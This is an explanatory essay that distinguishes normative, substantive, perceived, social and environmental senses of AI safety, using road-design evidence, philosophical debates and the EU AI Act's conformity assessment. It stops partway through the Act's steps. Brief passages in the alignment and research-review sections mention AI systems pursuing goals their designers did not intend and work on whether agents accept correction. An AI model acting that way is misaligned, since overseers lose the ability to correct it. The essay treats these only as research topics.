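# What "safe" means for AI systems: normative, perceived, substantive, social and environmental safety

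## Five things people mean when they call an AI system safe

Safety ordinarily means protection from harm, but engineers, regulators, companies and the public do not all mean the same thing when they call an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe. A regulator may mean that the system meets the applicable rules. An engineer may mean that it seldom hurts anyone in use, and a user may mean only that it does not make them uneasy. Other people are thinking of the system's effects on communities and institutions, or on the natural environment.

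The five meanings are normative, substantive, perceived, social and environmental safety. This division is a working distinction, not an established scheme. Highway engineers developed the first three ideas to talk about roads. Social and environmental safety come from policy writing, and each term has more than one use.

AI researchers have no agreed definition of safety. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop offered different definitions and agreed mainly that safety depends on context, according to the *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025). In programming languages, the word can refer to type safety, a guarantee that a program will not, for instance, treat text as a number. In generative AI, it can refer to the absence of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. In autonomous aircraft, it can refer to avoiding collisions.

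### Harm, risk and acceptable risk

Most technical definitions of safety start from harm. IEC 61508, an International Electrotechnical Commission standard, covers electronic systems that the safety of machinery and industrial plants depends on. The standard, as quoted in *IEC 61508 functional safety*, defines harm as physical injury or damage to people's health, caused either directly or through damage to property or the environment.

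Risk is the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. That is the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51, which international standards bodies issue to the people who draft safety standards. Keyence's *Risk and Safety*, a manufacturer's introduction to the subject, turns "combined" into a multiplication. A more careful version, in the glossary *Definitions and Terminology*, makes risk the expected value of the severity of harm, an idea that goes back to a paper by Abraham de Moivre in 1711. If a system can cause several harms, with probabilities p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, and severities s₁, s₂, s₃ and so on, then

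risk = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

The severities need agreed units, such as deaths, minor injuries, or the cost of cleaning up pollution. Anyone who wants a single total also has to decide how many minor injuries equal a death. The formula treats a one-in-a-million chance of 1,000 deaths and a one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death as the same risk, 0.001 expected deaths, although many people would work much harder to prevent the 1,000 deaths. Guide 51's looser wording allows for that preference.

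No useful machine is free of risk, so definitions of safety usually include a limit on risk. Acceptable risk is the level that a person, profession or public authority is prepared to allow for a given use. Electropedia, the IEC's online vocabulary, defines safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk", and the definition in Guide 51 is almost the same, with "not tolerable" in place of "unacceptable". Combined with the account of harm, this gives the common definition in safety engineering, which is freedom from unacceptable risk of harm to health, property or the environment.

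Safety standards treat environmental damage differently. ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) covers safety aspects that concern people, property or the environment. IEC 61508 counts environmental damage only if it then harms people. A chemical leak that killed fish but made nobody ill would fall within the scope of Guide 51 but would not be a harm under IEC 61508. A US definition, in a collection that the German research organisation Fraunhofer has put online, is stricter than both. It requires freedom from conditions that *can* cause death, injury, loss of property or environmental damage, with no acceptable level of risk, so few things in use would meet it.

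Where a definition does include a limit, calculation alone cannot show that a system is safe, because someone has to set the limit. A limit that suits one use may not suit another. Electropedia's *safety* (2023), an entry for electrical energy storage systems, includes a note that intolerable risk should be defined case by case. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, similarly calls for thresholds of acceptable risk that reflect the harms specific to each sector. The science foundation's workshop gave the example of a robot that spills water, which does less harm in a laboratory than in the home of a person who needs assistance.

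The IEC's vocabulary also cautions that "safety" changes its meaning in compound terms, a little in "product safety" and completely in "safety belt" or "functional safety". "AI safety" is another such compound. The philosophy paper *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) describes one reading of it as a technical branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify hazards and estimate how likely each one is. The definitions above apply to that reading with little change. Other readings are broader, and philosophers disagree about how broad the concept should be.

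### Normative and substantive safety on the road

In 1999 Ezra Hauer, a road-safety researcher at the University of Toronto, disputed the general assumption among engineers that a road built to geometric design standards was safe. These standards set a road's dimensions, such as the width of its lanes and the sharpness of its curves. Hauer argued that the people who wrote them had seldom known how many crashes a given dimension would lead to. A road built to standard therefore has what he called an "unpremeditated level of safety", because nobody chose how many crashes would result. Compliance alone does not show whether that level is high or low.

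The US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) has adopted two terms that its *Introduction to the Highway Safety Manual* credits to Hauer. Nominal safety refers to the use of standards to deliver safety, and substantive safety refers to a road's performance as measured by crashes, injuries and deaths. The agency concedes in the same document that many design values were shaped by considerations other than safety, and that the presumed link between standards and safety often does not exist.

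Normative safety means that a system meets the rules, standards or stated policies that apply to it. Some highway engineers use "normative" where Hauer used "nominal", and the idea extends easily to systems other than roads. Substantive safety, which engineers also call objective safety, means that the rate and severity of actual or expected harm in use are low, whether or not the system meets the rules.

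Engineers call a system "normatively safe" if it meets the norms that the relevant authority or company has adopted. Philosophers use "normative" for what ought to be, but a system can be normatively safe in the engineers' sense even if nobody ought to have adopted the norms it meets.

Lane width shows how normative and substantive safety differ. The design criterion for US interstate highways is a lane 12 feet wide. In *Nominal and Substantive Safety*, an official guide for engineers who want to depart from the criteria, a design with 12-foot lanes passes and one with 11-foot lanes fails. But a small change in width only slightly changes the expected number of crashes. Plotted against lane width, normative safety jumps from fail to pass at 12 feet, while substantive safety follows a smooth curve.

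The step can make an 11-foot lane look dangerous, though it may be only slightly worse than a 12-foot one, and can make any width beyond 12 feet look pointless. A research team writing for the National Academies observed that highway agencies have discouraged designers from exceeding the minimum because they presumed that extra width adds cost but no value. The team found that many criteria had been developed without knowledge of crash performance, or from models unrelated to it. It allowed one possible exception, the clearance under a bridge, where a tall truck either fits or does not.

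FHWA's *Foundations of Road Safety*, a training text, points out that a road that met every standard when it opened may become nominally unsafe when the standards change, even if its crash record stays the same. A road that meets all the criteria can also have more crashes than one that misses some of them. FHWA advises agencies to prioritize substantive safety.

That advice is hard to follow because substantive safety takes time to measure. An engineer can check a lane against a criterion with a tape measure, but establishing a road's safety performance, according to *Substantive Safety*, requires a record of the number, type and severity of crashes over a period long enough to give confidence that the record is representative. Engineers then compare that record with those of similar roads, since a rural two-lane road and a freeway interchange have different crash patterns. They also need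 to allow for exposure, the amount of use over which they count the harm, such as miles driven. Twenty crashes a year is a worse record for a farm road than for a busy freeway, where people drive many more miles.

Crashes may also be too rare for their counts to measure safety, especially crashes that involve pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers then use substitutes such as near misses. FHWA compares a risky road with no recorded crashes to a smoker who has not yet developed cancer. The definition of substantive safety therefore covers expected harm as well as past harm. But substitutes bring back the problem Hauer found in the standards. He warned against using any substitute for crashes while the link between the two remained conjecture, and against using it for so long that engineers forgot to ask about crashes at all.

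Standards are still useful. They help agencies control quality and work consistently, and designers can apply them before a road opens. Hauer's distinction between nominal and substantive safety is now part of professional training. The Institute of Transportation Engineers' *Foundations of Road Safety*, an outline of what road-safety professionals should know, includes the ability to explain both terms. Practice may have changed less. The advocacy group Transportation for America still maintains, in *To truly prioritize safety, federal guidance must be grounded in evidence* (2025), that current US design standards do not rest on evidence about safety. The group is campaigning to change the rules, but FHWA has conceded something close to its complaint.

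### Perceived safety and the roundabout

Perceived safety, also called subjective safety, is how safe people feel with a system or judge it to be. Rulebooks and crash records don't measure it. A Norwegian study of road measures contrasts it with objective safety.

Perceptions matter partly because people act on them. FHWA's training text gives the example of pedestrians who think an intersection is unsafe and cross mid-block instead, where they can more easily find a gap in traffic. Drivers who dislike turning left across several lanes may turn right and make a U-turn further on. Crash data do not explain such choices, so researchers use surveys and driving simulators.

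Roundabouts are the standard example of a design that has a good safety record but makes its users nervous. Traffic enters slowly and circulates in one direction, which nearly eliminates head-on and right-angle collisions. Hu's *Roundabouts*, a review for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body, collects studies of American intersections where a roundabout replaced traffic signals or stop signs. Injury crashes fell by 72% to 80%. FHWA's *Roundabouts Save Lives* (2025) gives a similar average fall of 82% in intersection crashes that kill or injure someone.

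Drivers are apprehensive before a roundabout goes in and come to support it once they have driven through it, a researcher explained in Streetsblog USA's *Study some roundabout designs slash crash injuries up to 85* (2022). Surveys support this. *Public opinion and traffic flow impacts of newly installed modern roundabouts* (Retting, Luttrell and Russell, 2002) found that 55% of drivers opposed the roundabouts before construction. After construction, support rose from 31% to 63%, and strong opposition fell from 41% to 15%. A longer study, *Long-term trends in public opinion following construction of roundabouts* (Retting, Kyrychenko and McCartt, 2007), covered six communities, where support ranged from 22% to 44% before construction and from 57% to 87% once the roundabouts had been in place for at least a year.

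These surveys are indirect evidence about perceived safety, since they asked whether drivers favoured roundabouts, and a driver may oppose one for fear of delay. The headline safety figures also don't apply to every roundabout, as most of the American studies looked at those with a single lane. Two-lane roundabouts have shown smaller reductions in crashes, and in some studies increases, although a study in Washington state found that crashes at them then fell by about 9% a year as drivers got used to them. Drivers may also come to support a design without fully understanding it. Near Bellingham, in the same state, support for a pair of two-lane roundabouts rose from 34% before construction to 70% more than a year after, but over 40% of drivers there still said that the signs and markings did not make clear what speed to drive or who had the right of way on leaving.

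The record also depends on whose injuries the researchers count. In European studies, pedestrian crashes fell by about 75% on average. At multi-lane American roundabouts, however, drivers failed to yield to pedestrians two to three times as often as at single-lane ones.

Feeling safe may not be a single feeling. For *Perceptions of safety* (2019), Posner, Christmas and colleagues held seven focus groups with 44 drivers and motorcyclists on behalf of Highways England, the company that then ran England's motorways and major roads. They concluded that feeling safe is mostly the absence of feeling unsafe, and that people feel unsafe in different ways. It may be an emotion or a considered judgement, its source may be known or unknown, and the person may or may not feel able to manage the risk. Focus groups of this size cannot show how common each experience is, but they give a reason to ask people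 when they last felt unsafe, as the researchers recommended, and not only how safe they feel in general.

### Social and environmental safety

Social safety means that a system does not cause or worsen harm to people's relationships, communities or institutions. Some such harms can't be broken down into injuries to particular people and damage to particular objects, as a road's crash record can. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) already includes institutions in its definition of AI safety, which is the property of avoiding unintended harmful outcomes to "individuals, environments, or institutions".

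Harm to an institution is different from harm to a large number of people. The science foundation's workshop contrasted one bad driver with a fleet of autonomous vehicles that all make the same unsafe choice. The fleet does far more damage, but a count of crashes would capture most of it, so it belongs largely to substantive safety. If students use an AI system to write their essays and teachers can no longer tell what anyone has learned, the school works less well even though nobody has had an accident.

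In an older use, "social safety" means protection from crime such as assault, burglary or vandalism. Writers on AI usually treat deliberate harm as a matter of security instead. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* uses intentional misuse to separate security from safety, and *AI Safety vs. AI Security* defines safety to cover only unintended outcomes. A reader who finds "social safety" in a policy document therefore has to check which meaning is intended.

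Environmental safety means that making or running a system does not cause unacceptable harm to air, water, land, climate or living things. For AI, this covers harm from the data centres that run the models, the factories that make the chips, and anything the software does. The term also has a narrower use, in which damage to the environment matters because it can harm people, as in IEC 61508. Polluted water, for example, counts because somebody may drink it.

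"Environment" can also mean everything around a system. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* uses the word this way in one passage, where safety means reducing the risks a system poses to its environment. It gives the example of car size, where a design that appeals to buyers may increase the danger to other road users. Pedestrians are part of a car's environment in this sense, so a claim that the car is safe for its environment might have nothing to do with air or water.

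### One hospital tool under the five senses

Imagine a hospital that buys an AI triage tool. The software reads the symptoms, vital signs and medical history of each patient who arrives at the emergency department, and ranks the patients by how urgently they need a doctor. The hospital's director announces that the tool is safe. The claim could mean any of the following:

- Normative safety: the tool has the approvals that medical-device law requires, and staff use it only for the kinds of patient those approvals cover.
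- Substantive safety: few patients die or deteriorate because the tool ranked them too low, given how many patients it ranks and how ill they are.
- Perceived safety: patients and nurses feel at ease with the rankings and judge them sound.
- Social safety: the tool does not wear down the trust between patients and staff, or lead people in some neighbourhoods to stop coming to the hospital.
- Environmental safety: making the tool's hardware and running its software does no unacceptable damage to air, water, land, climate or living things.

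## One concept of safety or several: the philosophical arguments

Three of the five senses of "safe" are ways of judging a system: by the rules (normative), by the harm it does (substantive) or by how people feel about it (perceived). The other two, social and environmental safety, specify what the system must not harm. Combining the two groups gives at least nine questions that a hospital could ask about its triage tool.

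| What the tool must not harm | By the rules | By the outcome | By feeling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | Does the tool have the approvals that medical-device law requires? | How many patients deteriorate because the tool ranked them too low? | Do patients and nurses feel at ease with the rankings? |
| The community | Does the hospital comply with the laws against discrimination? | Do people from every neighbourhood still come when they are ill? | Do residents see the tool as a threat to people like them? |
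| The natural environment | Does the data centre keep to its permits for water and emissions? | How much damage do its water use and emissions do? | Do people who live near the data centre worry about their water? |

In *Safe Design*, the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson (2006) separated two questions about an engineer's duties: what a design should be safe against, and what it means to be safe against a given thing. His example is a bridge. Engineers are held responsible if it collapses. But people also climb the arches, throw objects at passing ships, commit crimes in the dark spaces underneath and jump to their deaths, and engineers have traditionally not been held responsible for most of this. Someone who decides that a safe bridge should prevent suicides still has to decide how to judge success, for instance by whether the railing meets a height standard or whether fewer people die.

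The five senses of "safe" are therefore compatible and don't form a single scale, so a system can be both safe and unsafe without contradiction. For example, a navigation app might send commuters down a quiet residential street. The drivers arrive unhurt, so the app is substantively safe for its users. But if the traffic keeps away neighbours who used to meet there, the app is substantively unsafe for the community, even without an accident.

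Some cases fit the table less neatly. Suppose residents of one district wrongly believe the triage tool ranks them last, and stop coming to the hospital. This case fits the table only if it is counted twice, in the right-hand column as a mistaken judgement about the tool and in the middle column as real damage, because the hospital has lost part of the community it serves.

Rules raise a different problem because a rule can define what counts as harm. If a safety standard counts environmental damage only when that damage harms people, a factory's control system could comply fully and still let a leak kill fish. Choosing a standard therefore settles both how safety is judged (the table's column) and which kinds of harm count (its row).

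The rows may also be too coarse. Suppose a road authority puts up cable barriers that save many car occupants but kill a few more motorcyclists. Total deaths fall, so the road as a whole is substantively safer, but it is more dangerous for motorcyclists. The table doesn't separate them from car occupants, because both are road users. Dividing the first row would solve this, but there is no fixed point at which to stop dividing.

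A more serious objection is that, of the three, only substantive safety is really safety, while compliance and confidence are evidence for it, and often weak evidence. A nervous passenger on a sound aircraft is in no danger, and an exhausted pilot is dangerous even with a licence. Oxford University Press' *Risk and uncertainty*, a textbook summary for engineers, similarly separates the objective risk of an activity from its subjective risk, which depends on what a person believes. It adds that engineers need to attend to both, because a gap between them often causes tension with the public. That is a good reason to study perceptions, but it does not make them a kind of safety.

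The best defence of perceived safety is that the measure it is judged against may be incomplete. Researchers who study risk perception often compare the risk that people report with a calculated "objective" risk. Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, doubted that the calculated figure captures everything essential. If it leaves something out, people who fear a technology with a low figure may be responding to the missing part, and their fear is not simply a mistake. This does not make every fear well founded, and the objection that a claim about a system's safety is ultimately a claim about harm still seems right. The three terms remain useful because "it passed", "it has hurt few people" and "people trust it" need different evidence, and a speaker who says "it is safe" may mean any of them.

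### Doing what the designer intended

AI developers often also ask whether a system does what people want of it. They call this alignment, and some treat an aligned system as safe. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) objected that this confuses safety with an ordinary engineering requirement. A requirement sets out what a system should do to satisfy its stakeholders. What they want depends on their values, so Khlaaf considers alignment with human values to be another requirement. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to others, including harm it does while meeting every requirement.

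Khlaaf illustrates the difference with a self-driving car. The passenger wants to make a turn, so one requirement is that the car move into the correct lane beforehand. A car could meet that requirement by cutting in front of a lorry. The matching safety requirement forbids the car to cross a lane boundary if that would make another road user, travelling at a legal speed, accelerate, brake or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. For a braking driver, that limit means slowing by about 7 km/h every second. The safety requirement comes from asking who could get hurt when the car does what the passenger wants.

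A defender of alignment can answer that a full account of what people want would include the absence of harm, so a truly aligned car would also be safe. Khlaaf anticipates this reply and argues that even if designers include harm prevention in their intentions, they still need a separate risk assessment, because complex systems that meet well-meant specifications still cause harms that nobody had explored.

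This is a strong argument against relying on alignment alone. Khlaaf also denies that alignment is part of safety at all, which is harder to accept. By Khlaaf's own account, safety covers harm from failed attempts to carry out an intention as well as harm from the intention itself. A system that pursues a goal its designers did not intend is a failure of the first kind, and alignment research aims to prevent such failures.

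Khlaaf's account also shows that the table of nine questions leaves out the conditions of use. Engineers of self-driving cars specify an operational design domain, the set of conditions in which the car should work properly, such as certain roads and weather. General-purpose models come with no such limits. Khlaaf concludes that these models have so many possible uses, each with its own risks, that evaluating their safety has become intractable. A claim that such a model is safe remains incomplete until someone specifies the use and the setting, even if, as a developer could argue, customers are paying for generality.

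### Which harms count

Philosophers have argued more about what an AI system must not harm. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini defend a broad answer, which they call the Safety Conception. They propose that a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. This definition includes work on biased hiring software, on the energy that models consume, and on keeping terrorists from using a chatbot to make a weapon.

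Many researchers would probably agree with this if asked, but Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that practice in the field often differs. Some researchers and organisations reserve "AI safety" for catastrophic harm from future systems, which marginalises bias, privacy and misinformation. Others treat the field as a branch of safety engineering, which excludes work that doesn't use engineering methods, such as philosophical arguments about whether advanced systems would seek power, or proposals to license the largest models.

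The two philosophers use conceptual engineering to choose between these conceptions. They ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, regardless of what people now mean by the term. They say a good concept should explain why the work that everyone recognises as AI safety belongs together, and should help to reduce harm.

One argument for a broad concept of AI safety is that it explains more than a concept limited to catastrophes. Most technical work in the field, such as making models resist malicious inputs, is on existing systems and has no special connection with catastrophes. Different harms can also have the same cause. A language model can produce both hate speech and instructions for making a bomb because its training text contained such material. A concept of safety that covers the bomb instructions but not the hate speech hides this common cause.

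In their argument about reducing harm, Harding and Kirk-Giannini imagine three research communities. The first chooses its projects and experts solely by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI. The second considers only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only engineering. The two restricted communities will automatically pass over some useful projects, so the unrestricted one should prevent more harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that a narrow focus on future catastrophes would let companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

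This comparison proves less than it seems to, because a community defined as picking the most useful projects is bound to do best, and real funders cannot tell in advance which projects those are. Funders would also have to agree on a shared measure of severity to weigh a biased loan system against a small chance of catastrophe. A narrower field whose members know one kind of danger well might do better in practice.

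*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) gives a reason to pay this separate attention to at least one kind of danger. It treats existential safety, the prevention of risks to humanity's existence, as somewhat different from safety on a smaller scale. Many parties would want a say in governing an AI technology powerful enough to pose such a risk, so a solution that let only one of them oversee it would probably not satisfy the rest, a problem that the maker of a triage tool does not face.

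Harding and Kirk-Giannini respond to a related worry that a broad field would neglect catastrophes. They argue that under the Safety Conception, work on catastrophic harm loses only its automatic priority and will still come first if it reduces harm more than other work does. They suspect that it does not, but they offer no supporting estimate, and a reader who thinks catastrophe is fairly likely has no reason to agree.

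The philosophers also argue that the broad definition is not trivial, because it leaves out many moral questions about AI. Suppose a city uses software to allocate public housing, and the software harms nobody. Residents may still ask who gave the city the authority to decide this way, which is a question about power and legitimacy. If the software wrongly refused people housing, what they are owed would be a question of justice. Designing AI that gives citizens new forms of political representation would promote human flourishing, which is also different from reducing harm.

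Safety is hard to separate from legitimacy. Social safety includes freedom from harm to institutions, and a city government that loses its legitimacy has been harmed as an institution. The Safety Conception can therefore exclude a question described in terms of legitimacy but include the same question described in terms of harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini can accept some of this overlap, since they allow a piece of work to belong to more than one discipline. Their conception also classifies research projects, not systems. A project may aim to reduce harm and fail, and the definition doesn't specify how little harm a system must do to count as safe.

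Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, argue for a similarly plural field. They see three drawbacks in presenting AI safety as a project about existential risk. This framing may exclude researchers who care about safety but approach it differently. It could mislead the public into thinking that the field deals only with existential scenarios. And people who reject the predictions of existential risk may resist safety measures in general.

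Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers to find out what AI safety research studies. They searched two databases in November 2023 for work on AI or machine learning that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and added papers traced from 11 influential ones. The largest of the eight groups they identified was about noise and outliers, meaning faulty or unusual data that cause a model to make errors. The smallest was about undesirable behaviour. It includes work on whether an AI agent would accept correction, a central topic for researchers who worry about losing control of AI.

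The method partly explains the result. "Robust" is a common word in machine learning, and a search for it will find many papers about noisy data. The review also left out online forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where much of the discussion of existential risk happens, and included only some preprints. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge these gaps and describe their findings as a snapshot of peer-reviewed research. The findings refute the claim that AI safety is *only* about existential risk, but they cannot show how researchers divide their effort overall.

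The variety among the eight groups is also limited. They include adversarial attacks, lack of monitoring and badly specified systems, which are all ways for a system to go wrong, but none of the groups is defined by a risk to a community or the natural environment. A field may study many kinds of failure and still have a narrow idea of who or what those failures harm.

### Concept creep

Fearnley and Habli (2025), in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*, examine how the meaning of safety became so broad, without deciding whether the change is good overall. They borrow the idea of concept creep from the psychologist Nick Haslam, who introduced it in 2016 to describe the gradual widening of concepts to do with harm, such as bullying. In the 1970s, bullying meant aggression among children that was intentional, repeated and directed at someone less powerful. The word later came to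 include milder behaviour, such as unintentional or one-off acts, a change Haslam calls vertical creep. It also spread to new kinds of behaviour and new settings, such as shunning a colleague or abusing someone online, a change he calls horizontal creep.

Fearnley and Habli measure how far the concept of safety has crept from the common definition in safety engineering, which covers harm to health, property and the environment. Engineers have mostly taken harm to health to mean death, physical injury and severe psychological damage such as trauma.

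From there, they argue, safety in AI has crept horizontally to cover two new kinds of harm, existential risk and systemic harm. Systemic harm affects groups or institutions and arises from a social structure rather than a single event. The British government's AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, counted systemic discrimination and influence on democracy as relevant to safety. Safety has also crept vertically, because researchers now propose to test chatbots for their effects on users' moods and emotional wellbeing, not only for their potential to cause severe psychological injury.

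On this account, social safety mostly adds to the engineers' concept, but environmental safety does not, because that concept already covers the environment. Whether perceived safety widens the concept depends on whether it refers to a feeling or a judgment. If a chatbot makes a user anxious, the anxiety is a mild harm to health, so including it is an instance of vertical creep. If the user merely judges the chatbot to be dangerous, that is an opinion about harm and does not widen the concept.

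The choice of starting point is the weakest part of the argument. According to Harding and Kirk-Giannini, the focus on catastrophe is as old as the phrase "AI safety". If so, two traditions with different ideas of safety came to share one name, and existential risk did not enter AI safety from outside. Fearnley and Habli partly allow for this by noting that they are also tracking the shift from safety in general to AI safety. But that compares two fields, and it cannot by itself show that one concept grew over time. They quote policy documents and research papers but do not count how usage has changed.

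Safety engineers have not always had such a fixed list of harms either. Peter Ladkin discusses the engineer Nancy Leveson's definition of safety as freedom from accidents or losses. Anyone who uses it must first specify what counts as a loss. People usually agree on deaths, injuries, financial losses and environmental damage, but that agreement doesn't come from systems science. Under this definition, counting the erosion of democracy as a loss would be a new use of an old concept. Fearnley and Habli concede that other definitions exist and defend theirs as the dominant one, especially in industry. Its dominance is enough to show that current talk about AI goes beyond what most industrial safety standards cover.

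They argue that the wider meaning of "safe" encourages developers to look past data and model design to the people and organisations around a system. They also think it could improve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. When "safe" could refer to many harms, the developer has to specify which harms the argument covers, why those matter and for whom the remaining risk is acceptable.

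Broadening the concept of safety overloads it and makes it vague. After the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Britain, John Tasioulas, who directed the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, complained that its declaration had stretched safety beyond catastrophe and threats to life and limb. He said the term now covered human rights and the United Nations' development goals, or "pretty much all values under the sun". The journalist Reed Albergotti made a similar point by asking readers to imagine that the US agency that protects workers from physical harm was also responsible for preventing discrimination and retraining workers who had lost their jobs.

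Fearnley and Habli also warn of safetywashing, in which a company presents a general improvement in its model's abilities as progress on safety. A broader concept of safety makes this easier, because almost any improvement will reduce some harm.

A defender of the broad concept can reply that the agency's remit reflects how work is divided up. Discrimination harms people whether or not the office that handles it also handles falls from ladders, and several agencies can pursue different parts of safety. This answers Albergotti's point better than Tasioulas's. Tasioulas complained that the word "safety" no longer excludes anything, and dividing work among agencies does not restore its limits. The Safety Conception does, at least in theory, since it leaves out legitimacy, justice and flourishing. It would also leave out the parts of the development goals that aim to improve people's lives rather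 than protect them from AI.

Habli (2025), in *On the Meaning of AI Safety*, is more cautious. He writes that discrimination, misinformation and threats to democratic institutions are serious whether they belong to safety or to the broader subject of responsible AI. In his view, engineers should consider them where they are causally relevant, but the specialist methods of safety engineering are for controlling physical and psychological harm. However, an engineer who asks whether a risk is acceptable soon has to ask to whom, which is a question about fairness. Habli accepts this, and calls it counterproductive to consider safety in isolation from equity. He therefore distinguishes between methods more than between subjects. For example, fault analysis can trace how a triage tool missed a heart attack, but it is little help in explaining why a neighbourhood has lost trust in its hospital.

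### Safety and uncertainty

All these positions assume that someone can estimate how much harm a system will do. In 2006 the philosophers Niklas Möller, Sven Ove Hansson and Martin Peterson argued that safety also depends on how good the estimate is. They reasoned that two systems with the same expected harm may differ in how much anyone knows about them, so if risk means expected harm, safety is not simply the opposite of risk. *Safety and decision-making* (2006), a thesis from the Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, develops a concept of safety that explicitly includes this epistemic uncertainty, or uncertainty about the state of one's own knowledge.

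Suppose one triage tool has made no dangerous mistakes in 300 patients, and another has made 30 in 30,000, a rate of 0.1%. The first has the better record, but a tool with a true error rate of 1% would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 patients without a mistake. The second tool's true rate probably lies between about 0.07% and 0.14%, so a cautious hospital could reasonably regard it as safer. Statistics can at least describe this kind of uncertainty. The problem is worse if both tools learned from adults and the hospital treats children. Neither record is then strong evidence of how safe the tools would be, and there may be no formula for calculating how weak that evidence is.

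Hansson shows that engineers already act on this idea. They routinely build bridges to carry perhaps twice the heaviest load they expect. The reserve protects against loads and materials that turn out worse than foreseen, which a probability could in principle describe. It also protects against problems that are much harder to quantify: mistakes in the theory, unknown kinds of failure, and human error in the design.

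In Hansson's best-known argument, a shipbuilder produces a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. A risk analysis puts the probability of sinking so low that lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per expected life saved, and the money would save far more lives elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the calculation may be wrong and an error could be disastrous. The *Titanic* also had a reputation for being unsinkable, and it had lifeboats for only about half the people on board.

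Philosophers who follow the Bayesian approach, in which probabilities express degrees of belief, can accept the lifeboats without accepting a new concept of safety. On their view, the engineer has simply left out the probability that the analysis is mistaken. Let p be the probability that the ship sinks if the analysis is right, q the probability that the analysis is wrong, and r the probability that the ship sinks in that case. Then

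probability of sinking = (1 − q)p + qr

If p is one in ten million, q is one in a hundred and r is one in a thousand, the total is about one in 100,000. That is a hundred times the official figure, and almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake. With the correct total, ordinary expected harm may be enough to justify the lifeboats.

Hansson answers that nobody can supply q and r. It is hard to see how anyone could accurately adjust a calculation for the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong. People also react to new designs in ways to which no one can assign a meaningful probability. Drivers with better brakes, for example, sometimes drive faster or brake later. A Bayesian will still insist on a best guess. The disagreement makes little difference where good data exist, but for a new kind of AI system, whose behaviour in unfamiliar settings is uncertain, the guesses for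 q and r may matter more than the testing that went into p.

If safety includes uncertainty, a tool can, oddly, become safer without any change to its software. This happens if the hospital tests the first triage tool on another 30,000 patients and finds a rate of 0.1%. One might prefer to say that the tool was always equally safe and that people now have better grounds for saying so. *Safety and decision-making* accepts that the tool has become safer and treats safety as intersubjective, meaning that it rests on judgements that people can share and check, and not purely on facts about the object. Habli separates safety from confidence, so that safety is freedom from unacceptable risk and engineers report it with a stated degree of confidence. For most decisions, both approaches lead to the same practice of asking for the evidence along with the estimate.

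The word "unacceptable" is also a problem, because whether people accept a risk depends partly on what they get in return. A cancer patient may reasonably accept a drug that can damage the heart, but few doctors would call the drug safe. If safety meant only freedom from unacceptable risk, the drug would become safe once the disease was bad enough. Habli keeps the definition but asks those who decide on a risk to consider to whom it is acceptable and "given what else", and to involve the affected people or their representatives. This makes the benefits explicit but does not remove the difficulty. It would be clearer to state how large a risk is before asking whether it is worth taking.

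Hansson later claimed that the concept of safety is internally inconsistent. One tension that could support this claim is between an absolute sense of "safe", meaning free of all risk, and a relative sense, meaning that the risk is low enough. Many things are safe in the relative sense, but almost nothing is in the absolute sense. In *The Concepts of Risk, Safety, and Security*, Boholm, Möller and Hansson (2015) found that people often use "safe" in comparisons in everyday language, and took this as evidence against an all-or-nothing reading. The evidence is not conclusive, because people also say that one glass is fuller than another, even though a full glass has no room left.

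People can use a word with two meanings consistently if each speaker keeps to one of them, but that is difficult in public statements about safety. When a hospital's director announces that the triage tool is safe, the engineers may understand that its risk is below an agreed limit, while patients understand that it will not hurt them. The first patient it harms will seem to prove the director wrong, even if the risk was as low as the engineers believed. The director could avoid this problem by announcing instead that the tool makes fewer dangerous mistakes than the nurses did without it, because patients could not take that as a promise that it would make none.

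## Safety by the rules: evidence from laws, standards and company documents

To show that an AI system is normatively safe, someone sets a rule, someone checks the system against it using a test or a document, and someone certifies that the system complies. A tape measure is enough to check whether a lane on a US interstate meets the 12-foot width rule. By contrast, the rules for a hospital's triage tool run to hundreds of pages, much of the checking consists of reading documents, and the person who certifies the result may work for the company that sells the tool. The value of the certificate depends on who wrote the rule and who did the checking.

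### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, includes sorting job applications, scoring exams and deciding who can get a loan among its examples of high-risk uses. Before selling a high-risk system in the EU, the provider, usually the company that developed it, will have to complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements.

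For a company that sells software for sorting job applications, the route has five steps:

1. The company works out whether its system is high-risk. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, and recruitment is one of them. AI can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a lift or a medical device, that needs an independent check under other EU laws.
2. The company brings the system into line with the requirements. These cover risk management, training data, technical documentation, logging, instructions for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The company also needs a quality management system, meaning a set of written procedures for developing and maintaining its products.
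3. The company checks its own work. According to Springlex's *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control*, a copy of the legal text, it verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act. It then examines the technical documentation to judge whether the software meets the requirements, and confirms that the way it designed and monitors the software matches the documentation.
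4. The company signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark that allows sale across the EU, and registers the system in a public database.
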